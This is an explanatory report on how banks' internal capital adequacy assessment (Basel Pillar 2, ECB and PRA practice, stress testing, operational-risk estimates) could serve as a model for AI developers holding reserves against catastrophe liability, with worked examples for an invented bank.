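# Bank-Style Internal Capital Assessment as a Model for AI Developers' Catastrophe Reserves

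## Bank capital and the unpaid cost of an AI catastrophe

Banks fund most of their lending with borrowed money, mainly customers' deposits. Regulators therefore require every bank to raise part of its funding, called capital, from shareholders, who have no right to repayment, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Rules agreed in 2004 also require each bank to estimate how much capital it needs to cover its own risks and to defend that estimate to a supervisor, who can demand more. A government could require something similar of AI developers, the companies that build and release large AI models. Each would estimate the damages it might owe after a catastrophic incident, such as a terrorist using its model to make and spread a virus, and would keep a reserve to pay them.

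Bank capital mostly absorbs losses on the bank's own assets, especially loans that borrowers fail to repay. A developer's reserve would instead pay people outside the company, and only after the developer settled or a court found it liable.

### What capital is, and what it is not

People often speak of capital as money that a bank "holds" or "sets aside". Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, call this misleading. A balance sheet lists what a bank owns and, against that, where the funds came from. Capital belongs with the sources of funds, and its size is whatever remains when one subtracts the bank's debts from its assets. Here is a bank with $100 billion of assets, before and after some of its loans go bad:

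| $ billion | At the start | After losing 5 | After losing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Debts | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 3 | −2 |

The bank can still repay everyone it owes after a loss of $5 billion, but a loss of $10 billion makes it insolvent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) puts the right level of Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' equity) for the British banking system at about 13% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The Bank's policy committee arrived at this figure by weighing the harm of more expensive borrowing against the benefit of rarer and milder crises.

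Cash is an asset, while capital is on the other side of the balance sheet. A bank that raises $8 billion from shareholders and lends it all out has $8 billion of capital but none of that money in the vault. Similarly, an AI developer could have $50 billion of capital, all of it invested in data centres and chips, and be unable to pay a $5 billion judgment next month. Another could borrow $50 billion and leave it on deposit without increasing its capital, because the new debt offsets the new cash.

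A provision is an accounting entry for a loss or bill that a firm already expects. If a bank has mis-sold a product, it records the compensation it expects to pay, and its capital immediately falls by that amount. According to ACCA, an accountancy body, the international accounting standard IAS 37 allows a provision only if the firm has an obligation from a past event, can estimate the amount reliably, and will probably have to give up resources to meet it. The tests exist because companies used to book doubtful costs in good years to move profit into later ones. Under these tests, a developer cannot make a provision for a catastrophe that has not happened, so its reserve has to take some other form.

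A firm can pay an insurer to take on a loss, within the terms of the policy. If it holds capital instead, its shareholders bear the loss, whatever caused it.

Banks cover their expected loss, the average over time, through the interest they charge. They hold capital for unexpected loss, the amount by which a bad year's losses exceed that average. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. It can break even by charging all the borrowers slightly more than 5% interest. An AI developer could similarly charge its customers enough to cover the routine claims it expects, such as copyright or privacy suits. A catastrophe reserve would cover the unexpected losses that the developer could not recover through its prices in time.

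### The three pillars

The Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes the international standards for bank regulation, set its first minimum capital requirement in 1988, at 8% of risk-weighted assets. That accord sorted assets into a few broad categories and gave each a fixed weight. The committee's *Basel II* (2004) replaced it with three pillars. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital requirements, calculated by common formulas, for losses from loans, market prices and operational failures. Under Pillar 2, the bank assesses how much capital it needs (the internal capital adequacy assessment process, or ICAAP), and the supervisor reviews that assessment and can require more capital. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks so that investors can judge them too.

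The Basel Committee added Pillar 2 because formulas miss risks that are particular to one bank. Two banks might hold the same quantity of mortgages with the same risk weights, but one lends across a whole country and the other in a single mining town. A formula based only on the weights gives both the same requirement, even though the closure of one mine could ruin the second bank. This kind of concentration is the first example in the committee's *Supervisory review process*, the current text of Pillar 2. Its other examples include the effect of interest-rate changes on ordinary lending, which Pillar 1 leaves out, and the business cycle, which is outside the bank's control. *Prudential Capital Requirements for Banks*, a technical note from the International Monetary Fund by Sonbul Iskender, Seal and Carvalho (2026), describes the aim as capital that fits each bank's specific risks, instead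 of sole reliance on regulatory formulas. IFLR's *PRIMER* on Pillar 2 gives a similar history, in which the committee accepted that business models and some risks vary too much for common rules to capture, so banks would have to develop their own methods.

This approach would appeal to someone designing a rule for AI because nobody has a formula for the damages that a given model might cause, and the developer knows more about its model than any regulator does. The Basel Committee expects banks to develop a process for estimating even the risks they cannot measure precisely. It also warns that extra capital is no substitute for fixing inadequate controls, a caution that would also apply to a developer with a large reserve and poor safety practices.

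### A firm that cannot pay

Banks have capital rules partly because their owners do not bear the full cost of failure, and AI developers have a similar problem. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since they can lose only $30,000.

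If a model built by a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm, the developer's owners bear at most a tenth of the cost, however large the judgment. Victims bear the other $450 billion, or taxpayers do if the government steps in. Real harm could be far larger. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, which applies Shavell's problem to the leading AI firms, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

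Shavell argues that the cap on losses distorts two decisions, whether to engage in an activity at all and how much care to take once it is under way. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility stands to lose only the $100 million.

A developer that can lose at most $50 billion in a catastrophe that does $500 billion of harm may spend too little on preventing it. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and a $1 billion safety measure would cut the chance to 0.5%. The measure would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm (0.5% of $500 billion), so society should want it. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion), so a developer that looks only at its own costs will not buy it.

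Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of catastrophe at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the developer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, but a developer whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises *x + p(x)y*. At society's best level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The developer in the example, with *y* a tenth of *h*, stops when one more dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

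All of this assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes due care owes nothing, and Shavell found that this gives it a stronger incentive to be careful. Some firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they could cause will then take full care, because doing so frees them from liability. How much this helps with AI depends on whether courts can define due care, which seems difficult while the technology changes every few months. A negligence rule also creates a problem for a reserve, because when a careful developer causes a catastrophe, the victims have no claim on the money.

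Insurance alone will not cover the shortfall either. If the developer insured the whole $500 billion, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that its owners would never have borne. Shavell concluded that firms in this position may rationally buy little or no cover. A rule would probably have to compel developers to hold a reserve, whatever its purpose.

### Paying victims and making risk costly

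A reserve could serve two separate purposes, compensating people after a catastrophe and making the developer more careful beforehand. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways of forcing a firm to be able to pay, either by requiring it to have assets of its own or by letting it make up the difference with insurance. The table applies Shavell's reasoning to the $500 billion example, assuming strict liability, a 1% chance of catastrophe and fairly priced insurance.

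| Arrangement ($ billion) | Victims receive | Developer's expected cost from a catastrophe | Its saving if it halves the chance | Does it buy the $1 billion measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own assets of 50, no rule | 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Own assets of 250 | 250 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Insurance up to 500, insurer cannot observe care | 500 | 5 | 0.23 | No |
| Insurance up to 500, insurer can observe care | 500 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |

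The third row is the interesting one. Victims receive everything, and the developer is slightly *less* careful than it would be with no rule at all. Its premium of about $4.5 billion is the same whether or not it buys the safety measure, because the insurer cannot tell the difference. And having paid the premium, it has only about $45.5 billion of its own left to lose. Economists call this weakening of care under insurance moral hazard. The insured developer does at least face the whole expected cost of $5 billion when it decides whether to release the model, so the rule improves that decision even as it dulls care. If the insurer can inspect the developer's safety work and price accordingly, both decisions come out right. Much therefore depends on what an outsider can observe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the condition this way: insurance reduces harm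 overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover itself creates. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

Compensating victims and making risk costly to the developer can therefore require different designs. A public fund would compensate victims as well as a developer's reserve. To make risk costly, either the developer's own money has to be at stake or its premium has to depend on how safe the developer is. The amounts needed also differ. In the example, the safety measure is worth buying once the developer has more than $200 billion at stake, but full compensation takes $500 billion.

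In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always below the full harm, because a higher one shuts out people whose activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause. The 1986 paper's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 should be in business, but a rule requiring $2 million of assets might keep them out.

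Shavell thinks incentives justify such requirements better than compensation does, because courts are an expensive way to get money to victims. A 2002 survey of the American tort system found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. That average over ordinary cases may be a poor guide to a single enormous claim, where many victims could otherwise receive nothing.

To go from $50 billion to $250 billion in the second row of the table, the developer would need another $200 billion from its shareholders. In Shavell's main model people cannot raise money, so an asset requirement only keeps the poorest out and leaves everyone else's care unchanged. Companies can raise money, however, and Shavell points to work by the economist Rohan Pitchford in which a requirement leads owners to invest more in the firm, which then takes more care because it has more to lose. AI developers seem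 closer to Pitchford's case because they raise very large funding rounds, but investors who pay for chips may not be willing to pay for a reserve.

### Where the banking model fits badly

A bank's loss on a bad loan appears in its own accounts, and its shareholders bear it first, so bank capital rules do not have to deal with quite the gap between harm and loss that arises with AI developers. If a developer's model causes harm, the developer's assets may be untouched until somebody sues and wins, which could take years. For much of that time, the developer may not meet the accounting tests for a provision, which require a probable payment and a reliable estimate. Meanwhile, it can spend its money or pay it out to shareholders.

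An AI reserve also has a different purpose from bank capital. Supervisors want a bank to absorb losses and keep operating, because households and companies depend on its payments and loans. An AI reserve has to pay out even if the developer collapses, so it matters which assets make up the developer's $50 billion. Bank regulators deduct goodwill and other intangible assets when they calculate a bank's highest-quality capital, as Sonbul Iskender and colleagues note. Much of a developer's market value rests on expected future profits, and a catastrophe could wipe those out in the same week it created the claims.

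Banks' treatment of operational risk, which includes legal claims against the bank, is the nearest thing to a precedent. In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks that their Pillar 2 capital should also cover legal risk where the formulas don't fully cover it. Banks have therefore had to estimate rare and very large payments to outsiders, as an AI developer would have to do.

Few people have proposed applying the Basel rules directly to AI developers. Trout's list of market-based ideas for governing AI includes licensed private regulators, tax incentives and shared liability among firms, but no bank-style capital requirement. Friedman, who proposes the shared liability, borrows instead from the formulas that set each American bank's contribution to deposit insurance. A forum proposal for Basel-style reserves comes closer, but most of the design work remains undone.

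## How a bank assesses its own capital need

EU law requires every bank to assess how much capital it needs for its own risks and to maintain the amount it considers adequate. Banks can choose their own method, but the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has explained what it expects. The *Guide to the internal capital adequacy assessment process* (ICAAP; ECB, 2026) sets out seven principles, which cover the board's responsibility, the use of the results in running the bank, the two perspectives from which a bank should look at its capital, the identification of risks, the quality of capital, the measurement of risks, and stress testing. The ECB noted in June 2026 that such guides create no new legal obligations, but banks have good reason to follow this one because supervisors use the seven principles when they review each bank's ICAAP.

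For example, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold €8.0 billion of capital under the Pillar 1 formulas, but it might assess its own need at €9.5 billion.

| € billion | Pillar 1 formulas | Bank's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (borrowers fail to repay) | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Market risk | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Operational risk | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Interest-rate risk on ordinary lending | none | 1.2 |
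| Pension risk | none | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9.5 |

Pillar 1 has no formula for the last two risks. The bank has made long loans at fixed rates, so it would lose money if it had to pay more for deposits. Its pension fund may also be unable to cover the pensions it has promised its staff. For the three risks that Pillar 1 covers, the bank's figures add up to €7.8 billion, slightly less than the formulas give. The bank thinks the formulas overstate the risk in its lending and understate its operational risk.

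These proportions are fairly ordinary. In its report on banks' ICAAP practices, the ECB (2020) compared about a hundred banks' own totals with their Pillar 1 requirements at the end of 2018. The totals averaged 127% of Pillar 1, with a median of 122%. The invented bank's total is 119%. The totals varied widely between banks, however, and the ECB warned that the data had serious quality problems.

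### Listing the risks and deciding which matter

The bank starts by listing its risks, at least once a year and whenever something important changes, such as the launch of a new product. The ECB wants this list to be "gross", meaning that it includes each risk before counting any steps the bank takes to reduce it. The invented bank might use derivatives to cancel most of its interest-rate risk. Under the ECB's guide, it should still list the whole risk, check how well the derivatives work, and look for new risks they bring, such as the other party to the contract failing.

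If the bank listed only what remained after the hedge, nobody would have a reason to check the hedge. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving a misuse risk off its list on the grounds that its model refuses dangerous requests. The gross approach applies only to the list, and the bank may count the hedge when it later works out how much capital it needs.

British supervisors are stricter about operational risk. In *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)*, which takes effect in January 2027, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) asks banks to estimate at least one loss for each scenario assuming that their controls may fail. It also does not let banks use insurance to reduce the capital figure.

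The ECB expects each bank to list its risks in its own terms instead of copying the regulator's categories, and the Prudential Regulation Authority warns that a bank which merely tries to replicate the regulator's methods is not carrying out its own assessment. Even so, a third of the 37 banks whose 2019 submissions the ECB studied closely used the regulatory Pillar 1 figure for operational risk unchanged.

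Next, the bank's board decides which risks are material, which roughly means large enough to affect whether the bank's capital is adequate. Each bank writes its own definition, and the board has to justify leaving any risk out. For every material risk, the bank either assigns capital or documents why not. Banks in the ECB's 2020 report considered 29 kinds of risk material on average and measured 11 separately, including the others in broader groups.

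A bank could avoid measuring an awkward risk by calling it immaterial, so its reasons for doing so matter a lot. Of the 37 banks, for example, 26 had considered climate-related risks, but only eight of them thought the risks material, and the ECB found that the banks had not worked out their criteria well. Some of the other 18 may have been right, but a supervisor cannot easily tell without clear criteria.

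The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank that dismisses a risk to show evidence of how it reached that conclusion. It also tells banks not to divide their lending into so many parts that each looks immaterial even though the total is material. An AI developer could understate harms in the same way, for example by listing every type of weapon separately so that each seems negligible.

### Putting a number on each risk

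Banks often express the size of a risk as economic capital, which is the loss at a chosen percentile minus the expected loss. Let *L* be the loss over one year, *E[L]* its average, and *Q* the amount that *L* will not exceed with 99.9% probability. Then:

*economic capital = Q − E[L]*

Suppose the invented bank expects to lose €0.2 billion a year to fraud, errors and lawsuits, and puts the 99.9th percentile of those losses at €1.7 billion. Its economic capital for operational risk is the difference, €1.5 billion, as shown in the table. The bank should subtract the expected loss only if it already covers it some other way, such as through the prices it charges. Otherwise its capital has to cover that loss as well.

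The ECB does not prescribe a percentile or a method. Its guide asks that a bank's assumptions be, overall, about as cautious as those in the internal models some banks use for Pillar 1, for which the benchmark is 99.9%. A bank can choose a lower percentile if its other assumptions are stricter, for instance about how closely its losses move together. By 2019, 99.9% had become the most common choice, although some banks went as high as 99.99%. British supervisors accept a 1-in-1,000-year standard for operational risk and a 1-in-200-year standard for pension risk.

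When the risk is a single, very rare event, economic capital depends heavily on the chosen percentile. Suppose an event has a 1-in-2,000 chance of happening each year and would cost €20 billion. The expected loss is €10 million a year. Because there is a 99.95% chance of no loss, the loss at the 99.9th percentile is zero, and the bank needs no capital for the event. At the 99.99th percentile, the capital need is almost €20 billion.

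A bank with thousands of loans is less exposed to this problem because its losses build up across many borrowers. An AI developer whose main worry is one catastrophe would face it directly, since its reserve could depend almost entirely on whether it estimated the annual chance of that catastrophe at just above or just below one in a thousand.

The bank then adds its figures together. A bank is unlikely to have its worst year for loans, lawsuits and pensions at once, so some banks subtract an amount for diversification. In the ECB's 2020 report, the average reduction was 12%, which would lower the invented bank's total from €9.5 billion to about €8.4 billion.

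The ECB tells banks to be cautious about reducing their total capital need for diversification between types of risk, and to report the total before the reduction too. In a crisis, losses that usually come separately can arrive together and make each other worse. A sharp rise in interest rates, for example, could reduce the value of the bank's fixed-rate loans while pushing other borrowers into default. Supervisors, as a matter of principle, give no credit for this diversification when they review a bank. The invented bank's €9.5 billion is a simple sum for the same reason.

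### When there are no data

The ECB's guide is most relevant to AI where it covers risks that are hard to measure. A bank may not leave out a risk because it is difficult to quantify or the relevant data do not exist. It has to set a "sufficiently conservative" figure using all the relevant information and develop a method for estimating unexpected losses, with expert judgement if need be. If the method is uncertain, the bank should be more cautious. It should also keep the figure as comparable as possible with its other figures. If it measures its loans against a 1-in-1,000-year loss, for example, it should not measure an unfamiliar risk against a merely bad year.

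Suppose the invented bank has never suffered a cyberattack that destroyed its customer records. Based on its past losses alone, it would put the 99.9th percentile for operational risk at €1.2 billion, which gives economic capital of €1.0 billion. The bank could ask its engineers, lawyers and fraud specialists to describe such an attack in detail, assuming the backups fail. They would estimate the cost of restoring the systems, compensating customers and paying fines, and judge how likely the attack is. If they conclude that including the attack raises the 99.9th percentile to €1.7 billion, economic capital rises to the €1.5 billion in the table.

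The Prudential Regulation Authority asks for scenarios like this one, including events that have not yet happened. The bank has to describe each scenario, estimate its impact and likelihood, and explain how it combined the scenarios into one capital figure. For the largest banks, good practice includes trained facilitators, challenge from risk staff who are independent of the exercise, and comparison of the estimates with actual losses over time.

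This determines whether a risk belongs in the total, but not how large the figure for it should be. "Sufficiently conservative" has no numerical meaning, and experts who have never seen an event will struggle to tell a 1-in-1,000-year loss from a 1-in-100-year one.

Banks' record is not very encouraging. Only slightly more than half of the 37 banks in the ECB's sample explicitly responded to uncertainty in their methods by being more cautious. When supervisors closely examined banks' risk measurements in 2019, they found material deficiencies in half of them. And banks have far more data on most of their risks than anyone has on AI catastrophes.

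Even so, a similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from putting down zero because it doesn't know how much capital it needs. The developer would have to propose a number and defend it, and the regulator could then argue about whether the number was too low.

### Comparing the total with the capital available

The bank compares its €9.5 billion capital need with the capital it has available, which it cannot simply take from its regulatory returns. Suppose it has €14 billion of regulatory capital, of which €12 billion is shareholders' equity and €2 billion is Tier 2 debt. It also owns government bonds that are worth €0.6 billion less than its accounts show. The ECB expects the bank to leave out the Tier 2 debt, because its holders bear losses only if the bank fails, and to deduct the loss on the government bonds. That leaves €11.4 billion, which is €1.9 billion more than the bank needs.

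This comparison belongs to what the ECB calls the economic perspective. The bank values its assets, debts and risks at what they are worth today, regardless of how accounting rules treat them, and checks whether its capital could absorb the losses, usually over one year. Under the normative perspective, the bank projects its regulatory figures over at least the next three years to check whether it would keep meeting its legal and supervisory requirements in both expected and adverse conditions.

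The same event can look very different from the two perspectives. In the ECB's example, a rise in interest rates immediately cuts a bank's economic value by €100 million, but it reduces reported profits by between €10 million and €15 million a year. After three years, only €38 million of the loss has reached the accounts. The ECB therefore wants banks to use both perspectives and to let the findings from one inform the other. In 2019, however, almost half of the banks in its sample had not properly developed the economic perspective.

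A developer's accounts could lag in a similar way, because claims from a catastrophe might take years to meet the tests for a provision. A rule for AI that borrowed only the normative perspective could miss those claims until then.

### The assessment is not itself a requirement

The ICAAP does not by itself oblige a bank to hold more than the formula minimum. The invented bank's Pillar 1 requirement is still €8.0 billion, even though its own assessment comes to €9.5 billion. Its supervisor can demand more and will use the assessment as evidence, but the add-on need not equal the €1.5 billion difference.

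A bank's own estimate of its capital need can be lower than the Pillar 1 requirement, because the ECB does not treat Pillar 1 as a floor for internal estimates. In the 2020 ECB report, about one bank in five had an estimate below Pillar 1, and the estimates of the largest international banks were 11% below it on average. Banks with lower estimates still had to meet the Pillar 1 requirement in full.

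The law requires banks to maintain the capital they consider adequate. Each bank sets its own threshold, and the ECB expects a bank that falls below it to take action and explain how it will recover. Many banks also aim for a management buffer, which is extra capital above the official requirements that helps them keep paying dividends and reassure investors. The ECB revised its guide in July 2026 partly to clarify that this buffer is the bank's own view of what it needs, not a supervisory requirement.

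If a government copied only this part of the banking rules, a developer would have to write an assessment and take it seriously, but it might not have to fund a reserve of the size it calculated unless a separate rule required it to.

### Stress tests and working back from failure

In an ordinary stress test, the bank picks a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession, and estimates how it would affect the bank's capital. The ECB expects banks to review their vulnerabilities every year and to check at least quarterly that their scenarios still make sense. Stress tests can reveal losses that a statistical model has missed, for example because the model's data come only from calm years.

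Banks choose their own scenarios, and they seem to choose fairly mild ones. The ECB found that the worst scenarios in banks' 2019 submissions cut their ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by 3.3 percentage points on average. The 2018 EU-wide test, which used a common scenario, cut it by 4.8 points for the same banks. The EU-wide test's stricter assumptions may explain part of the gap. It is harder to excuse that no bank explicitly took action in response to its results, even though in some tests the risks came close to the bank's available capital or exceeded it.

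A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure, or something close to it, and works back to the events that could cause it. The ECB expects banks to run one at least every year to challenge the rest of the assessment. A bank might discover, for example, that a risk it left off its list could plausibly lead to its failure.

For 2026, the ECB replaced the banks' own reverse stress tests with a common exercise. Its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) covers 110 banks. The ECB told each bank to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its capital ratio by at least three percentage points, slightly more than the typical fall in past crises. The banks could not assume any new government support. For the invented bank, whose €12 billion of equity gives it a ratio of 12%, a three-point fall means losing about €3 billion.

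The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions and interruptions to energy supplies. About a quarter explicitly included a conflict in the Middle East. The ECB also asked which operational disruptions might accompany each scenario, and 86 banks named cyberattacks, although losses of this kind did not count towards the three points.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB pointed out that a bank that needs an implausibly large shock may be very safe, or its models may not respond enough to shocks. Some banks' scenarios also had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble.

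The banks' recovery plans looked reasonable individually, but many relied on the same measures. Of the participating banks, 59% would cut or suspend dividends, 40% would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. Selling assets or issuing shares would be much harder in a crisis when many other banks were trying to do the same. A developer that planned to raise money from investors after a catastrophe would face a similar objection, since those investors would know that claims were coming.

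Reverse stress testing is attractive for AI because it can begin without probability estimates. A developer could ask what events would leave it unable to pay its victims, even if it had no idea how likely they were. It would have to consider likelihood later, when deciding which of those events warrant money or a change of plan.

### Checking the methods and signing the result

Someone who did not build the bank's methods has to validate them. The ECB accepts several arrangements, depending on the bank's size and complexity. The validators might work in a separate unit under a different senior manager, in a separate unit under the same manager, or in the same unit as the builders, as long as they are different people. Internal auditors should not do this work. The bank can hire outsiders, but it remains responsible for the result.

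Validators are independent of the people who built the model, but not necessarily of the bank. When losses are frequent, they can compare the model's predictions with results. For a 1-in-1,000-year loss, a decade of records is little help in checking the estimate, so they have to judge the assumptions and reasoning behind it.

Each year, the bank's board signs a capital adequacy statement, which gives its view of whether the bank has enough capital and why. According to an ECB clarification from July 2026, the statement should run to about fifteen pages, short enough for every board member to take full responsibility for it. The bank sends it to its supervisors by 15 March, together with its latest capital plan, three-year projections and risk figures. The bank should also show that it uses the results in decisions such as pricing loans, setting bonuses and paying dividends, because supervisors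 might otherwise suspect that it had produced the assessment just for them.

The package includes a reconciliation between the bank's own figures and Pillar 1. The invented bank would first subtract from its €9.5 billion the €1.7 billion for interest-rate and pension risk, which Pillar 1 does not cover. To the remaining €7.8 billion, it would add €0.8 billion for credit risk, then subtract €0.1 billion for market risk and €0.5 billion for operational risk, to reach €8.0 billion. It would have to explain each difference, citing reasons such as a different percentile or a different assumption about how many borrowers default together. The supervisor can then see that the bank's lower figure for credit risk more than offsets its higher figures for the other two, and can challenge each figure separately.

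The ECB also expects the board's statement to name the main weaknesses in the bank's own assessment and explain what the bank is doing about them.

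## How supervisors check the assessment and add to the requirement

In Europe and Britain, supervisors review a bank's ICAAP through the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP). The supervisor judges whether the bank has found all its material risks and has enough capital, of good enough quality, to cover them. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) may meet the bank's directors to see whether they understand the assessment, and it expects managers to defend the reasoning as well as the numbers. *The PRA's methodologies for setting Pillar 2 capital* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, explains how the regulator reaches its own figures. The PRA reviews major British banks every year and the rest every two to four years.

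### Testing the list and the models

Comparing a bank's list of risks with records it keeps for other reasons can reveal omissions that rereading the list would not. In trading, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority considers it good practice for a bank to check its list of hard-to-sell positions against its collateral disputes and the assets it has to value without a market price. If a position appears in a dispute file but not on the list, somebody has to explain why. A regulator could compare an AI developer's list of risks with its incident reports in the same way.

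Supervisors also examine a model's structure, its inputs, who controls it and whether the bank's staff understand its limits. If a bank uses its own model to assess unusual loans but does not explain it well enough, the Prudential Regulation Authority may substitute conservative assumptions. Secrecy then costs the bank money, which seems a useful precedent for dealing with developers that treat their methods as trade secrets.

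A dispute over loans to foreign governments shows how a supervisor can argue about a rare event. The Prudential Regulation Authority wanted a minimum risk weight of 5% for governments in the second and third credit grades. Some banks objected, and one suggestion was 2.5%. The data, which covered 1993 to 2003, contained no defaults by such governments within one year. In its *Pillar 2A review* (2026), the regulator replied that an absence of defaults does not make the probability zero, and it looked at defaults over longer periods. It also tried various default probabilities and loss rates in the standard formula, and found that only implausibly low values produced a weight of 2.5%. A regulator could similarly calculate the annual chance of catastrophe that a developer's reserve implies and judge whether it is plausible.

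For some risks, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has its own model. Banks often promise to lend to a heavily indebted company and plan to sell the loan to other investors, who may stop buying in a crisis. The PRA estimates the loss using the worst six-month price falls from the global financial crisis, so the method depends on having a past crisis to measure. The falls range from 10% for A-rated loans to 45% for CCC-rated ones. For a bank with €1 billion of B-rated commitments, a 35% fall would mean a loss of €350 million. The PRA then reduces this estimate for deals that would not go ahead, for fees, and partly for hedges.

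Supervisors also compare each bank with its peers and review one another's decisions for consistency. One respondent to the British consultation complained that a bank could be penalised for its peers' weaknesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority answered that peer comparison provides context and does not replace an assessment of the bank's own evidence. Comparison does not reveal a mistake that all the peers share, and there are only a few leading AI developers to compare.

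### The British method for operational risk

Operational risk is the nearest precedent for AI liability. For the largest banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority divides it into conduct and non-conduct risk. Conduct risk covers losses from how a bank treats its clients and designs its products, such as compensation for mis-selling. Non-conduct risk covers the rest, including fraud, cyberattacks and system failures. The regulator makes three estimates of the 1-in-1,000-year non-conduct loss, labelled C1, C2 and C3.

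For C1, the regulator starts with the operational losses that the bank forecasts for the next year or so, then estimates unexpected losses using an assumed relationship between the two. If it assumed the 1-in-1,000-year loss was nine times the expected loss, a forecast of €0.1 billion would give €0.9 billion. This method is simple, but a bank's routine losses may be of little use for estimating its rare ones.

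C2 starts from actual losses. For each type of event, the regulator averages the bank's five largest losses in each year, over a five-year period, and extrapolates using a Pareto distribution. It then uses whichever event type gives the largest capital requirement. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss *L* exceeds *x* is:

*P(L > x) = (m / x)^α*

Here *m* is the smallest loss the distribution covers, and *α* is the shape parameter. A lower *α* means a fatter tail, which makes enormous losses more likely. To simplify the regulator's calculation a little, suppose the invented bank suffers on average one fraud a year that costs more than €10 million. The loss it would exceed once in 1,000 years is then €10 million × 1,000^(1/*α*). This is about €0.3 billion when *α* is 2, €1.0 billion when it is 1.5, and about €3.2 billion when it is 1.2.

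The bank's record is the same in all three cases. The regulator chooses *α* for each event type and applies the same value to every bank, so that choice can matter more than the bank's own record.

C3 uses the bank's scenarios. For each one, the bank provides either a frequency and at least two possible severities, or at least two estimates of the annual impact. The regulator fits a fat-tailed distribution to these figures and uses it to estimate the 1-in-1,000-year impact. It calls the distribution "calibration-free", which seems to mean that the bank's figures alone determine the curve. The regulator then adds up the five largest impacts and subtracts a fixed allowance for diversification, the same for all types of bank.

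Suppose the bank's experts think cyberattacks will cost it at least €50 million in one year out of ten, and at least €200 million in one year out of 100. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, each tenfold fall in likelihood multiplies the loss by four, so the 1-in-1,000-year loss is €800 million. If the experts had said €150 million instead of €200 million, the multiplier would be three and the result would be €450 million, so lowering one guess by a quarter lowers the result by 44%.

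The table compares the three estimates for the invented bank. The multiplier, the shape parameter and the diversification allowance are also invented.

| Estimate | Starting point | Extrapolation or adjustment | Result (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Forecast losses of €0.1 billion a year | Nine times the expected loss | 0.9 |
| C2 | One fraud above €10 million a year | Pareto tail with *α* = 1.5 | 1.0 |
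| C3 | Five worst scenarios, €1.8 billion in total at the 1-in-1,000-year level | 30% off for diversification | 1.3 |

An AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe would have nothing to enter for C2, and its C1 would mostly reflect routine claims, so it would have to rely mainly on C3.

### What makes a scenario exercise acceptable

C3 is very sensitive to the experts' answers, so it matters how the bank obtains them. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects every bank to base its scenarios on its register of risks, and to combine a top-down view of the main dangers with detailed information from lower levels of the bank. The scenarios should cover every relevant category of event in the Basel rules, including fraud by staff, fraud by outsiders, workplace safety, damage to buildings and system failures. The bank also has to consider how changes in its business or the outside world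 could affect its exposure to severe events.

The bank must also justify the combined capital figure, including how it allowed for links between scenarios. For instance, a cyberattack might make fraud easier, so treating the two as independent would understate the total. Smaller banks can use a simpler method of combining scenarios if they can justify it and the result is still prudent.

The regulator lists further good practices for the largest banks. The exercise should be repeatable and designed to limit bias, and participants should receive relevant, objectively selected data. Each estimate should have a clear link to what drives the loss. For the invented bank's cyberattack, the estimate might be the number of customer records multiplied by the likely compensation for each. If the bank uses other firms' losses, it needs a systematic rule for when they are relevant, and periodic independent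 review. It may subtract an amount for diversification between kinds of operational risk only if it has evidence that their losses are weakly correlated, and it should allow for the correlation possibly strengthening in a crisis.

When a large bank follows these practices, the regulator gives more weight to the bank's own assessment. Otherwise, the regulator relies more on C1, C2 and C3. This rewards a bank for doing the assessment well, although a careful process can still produce a wrong number.

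One respondent asked whether a bank could use a single scenario for several regulatory purposes, such as planning how to keep its services running. The Prudential Regulation Authority said that banks may draw on the same underlying events but should not rely on one scenario for every purpose. AI developers might be tempted to reuse the threat scenarios from their safety policies, but those scenarios would probably leave out who could sue and for how much.

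### Judgement, and what the regulator keeps to itself

The three estimates for the invented bank range from €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion. Supervisors choose the final figure after considering this range, the quality of the bank's own assessment, how far they trust its scenarios and loss data, how well it manages operational risk, and how it compares with its peers. They do not calculate the figure mechanically from past losses, because the bank may since have fixed whatever caused them. Suppose they settle on €1.0 billion for non-conduct risk.

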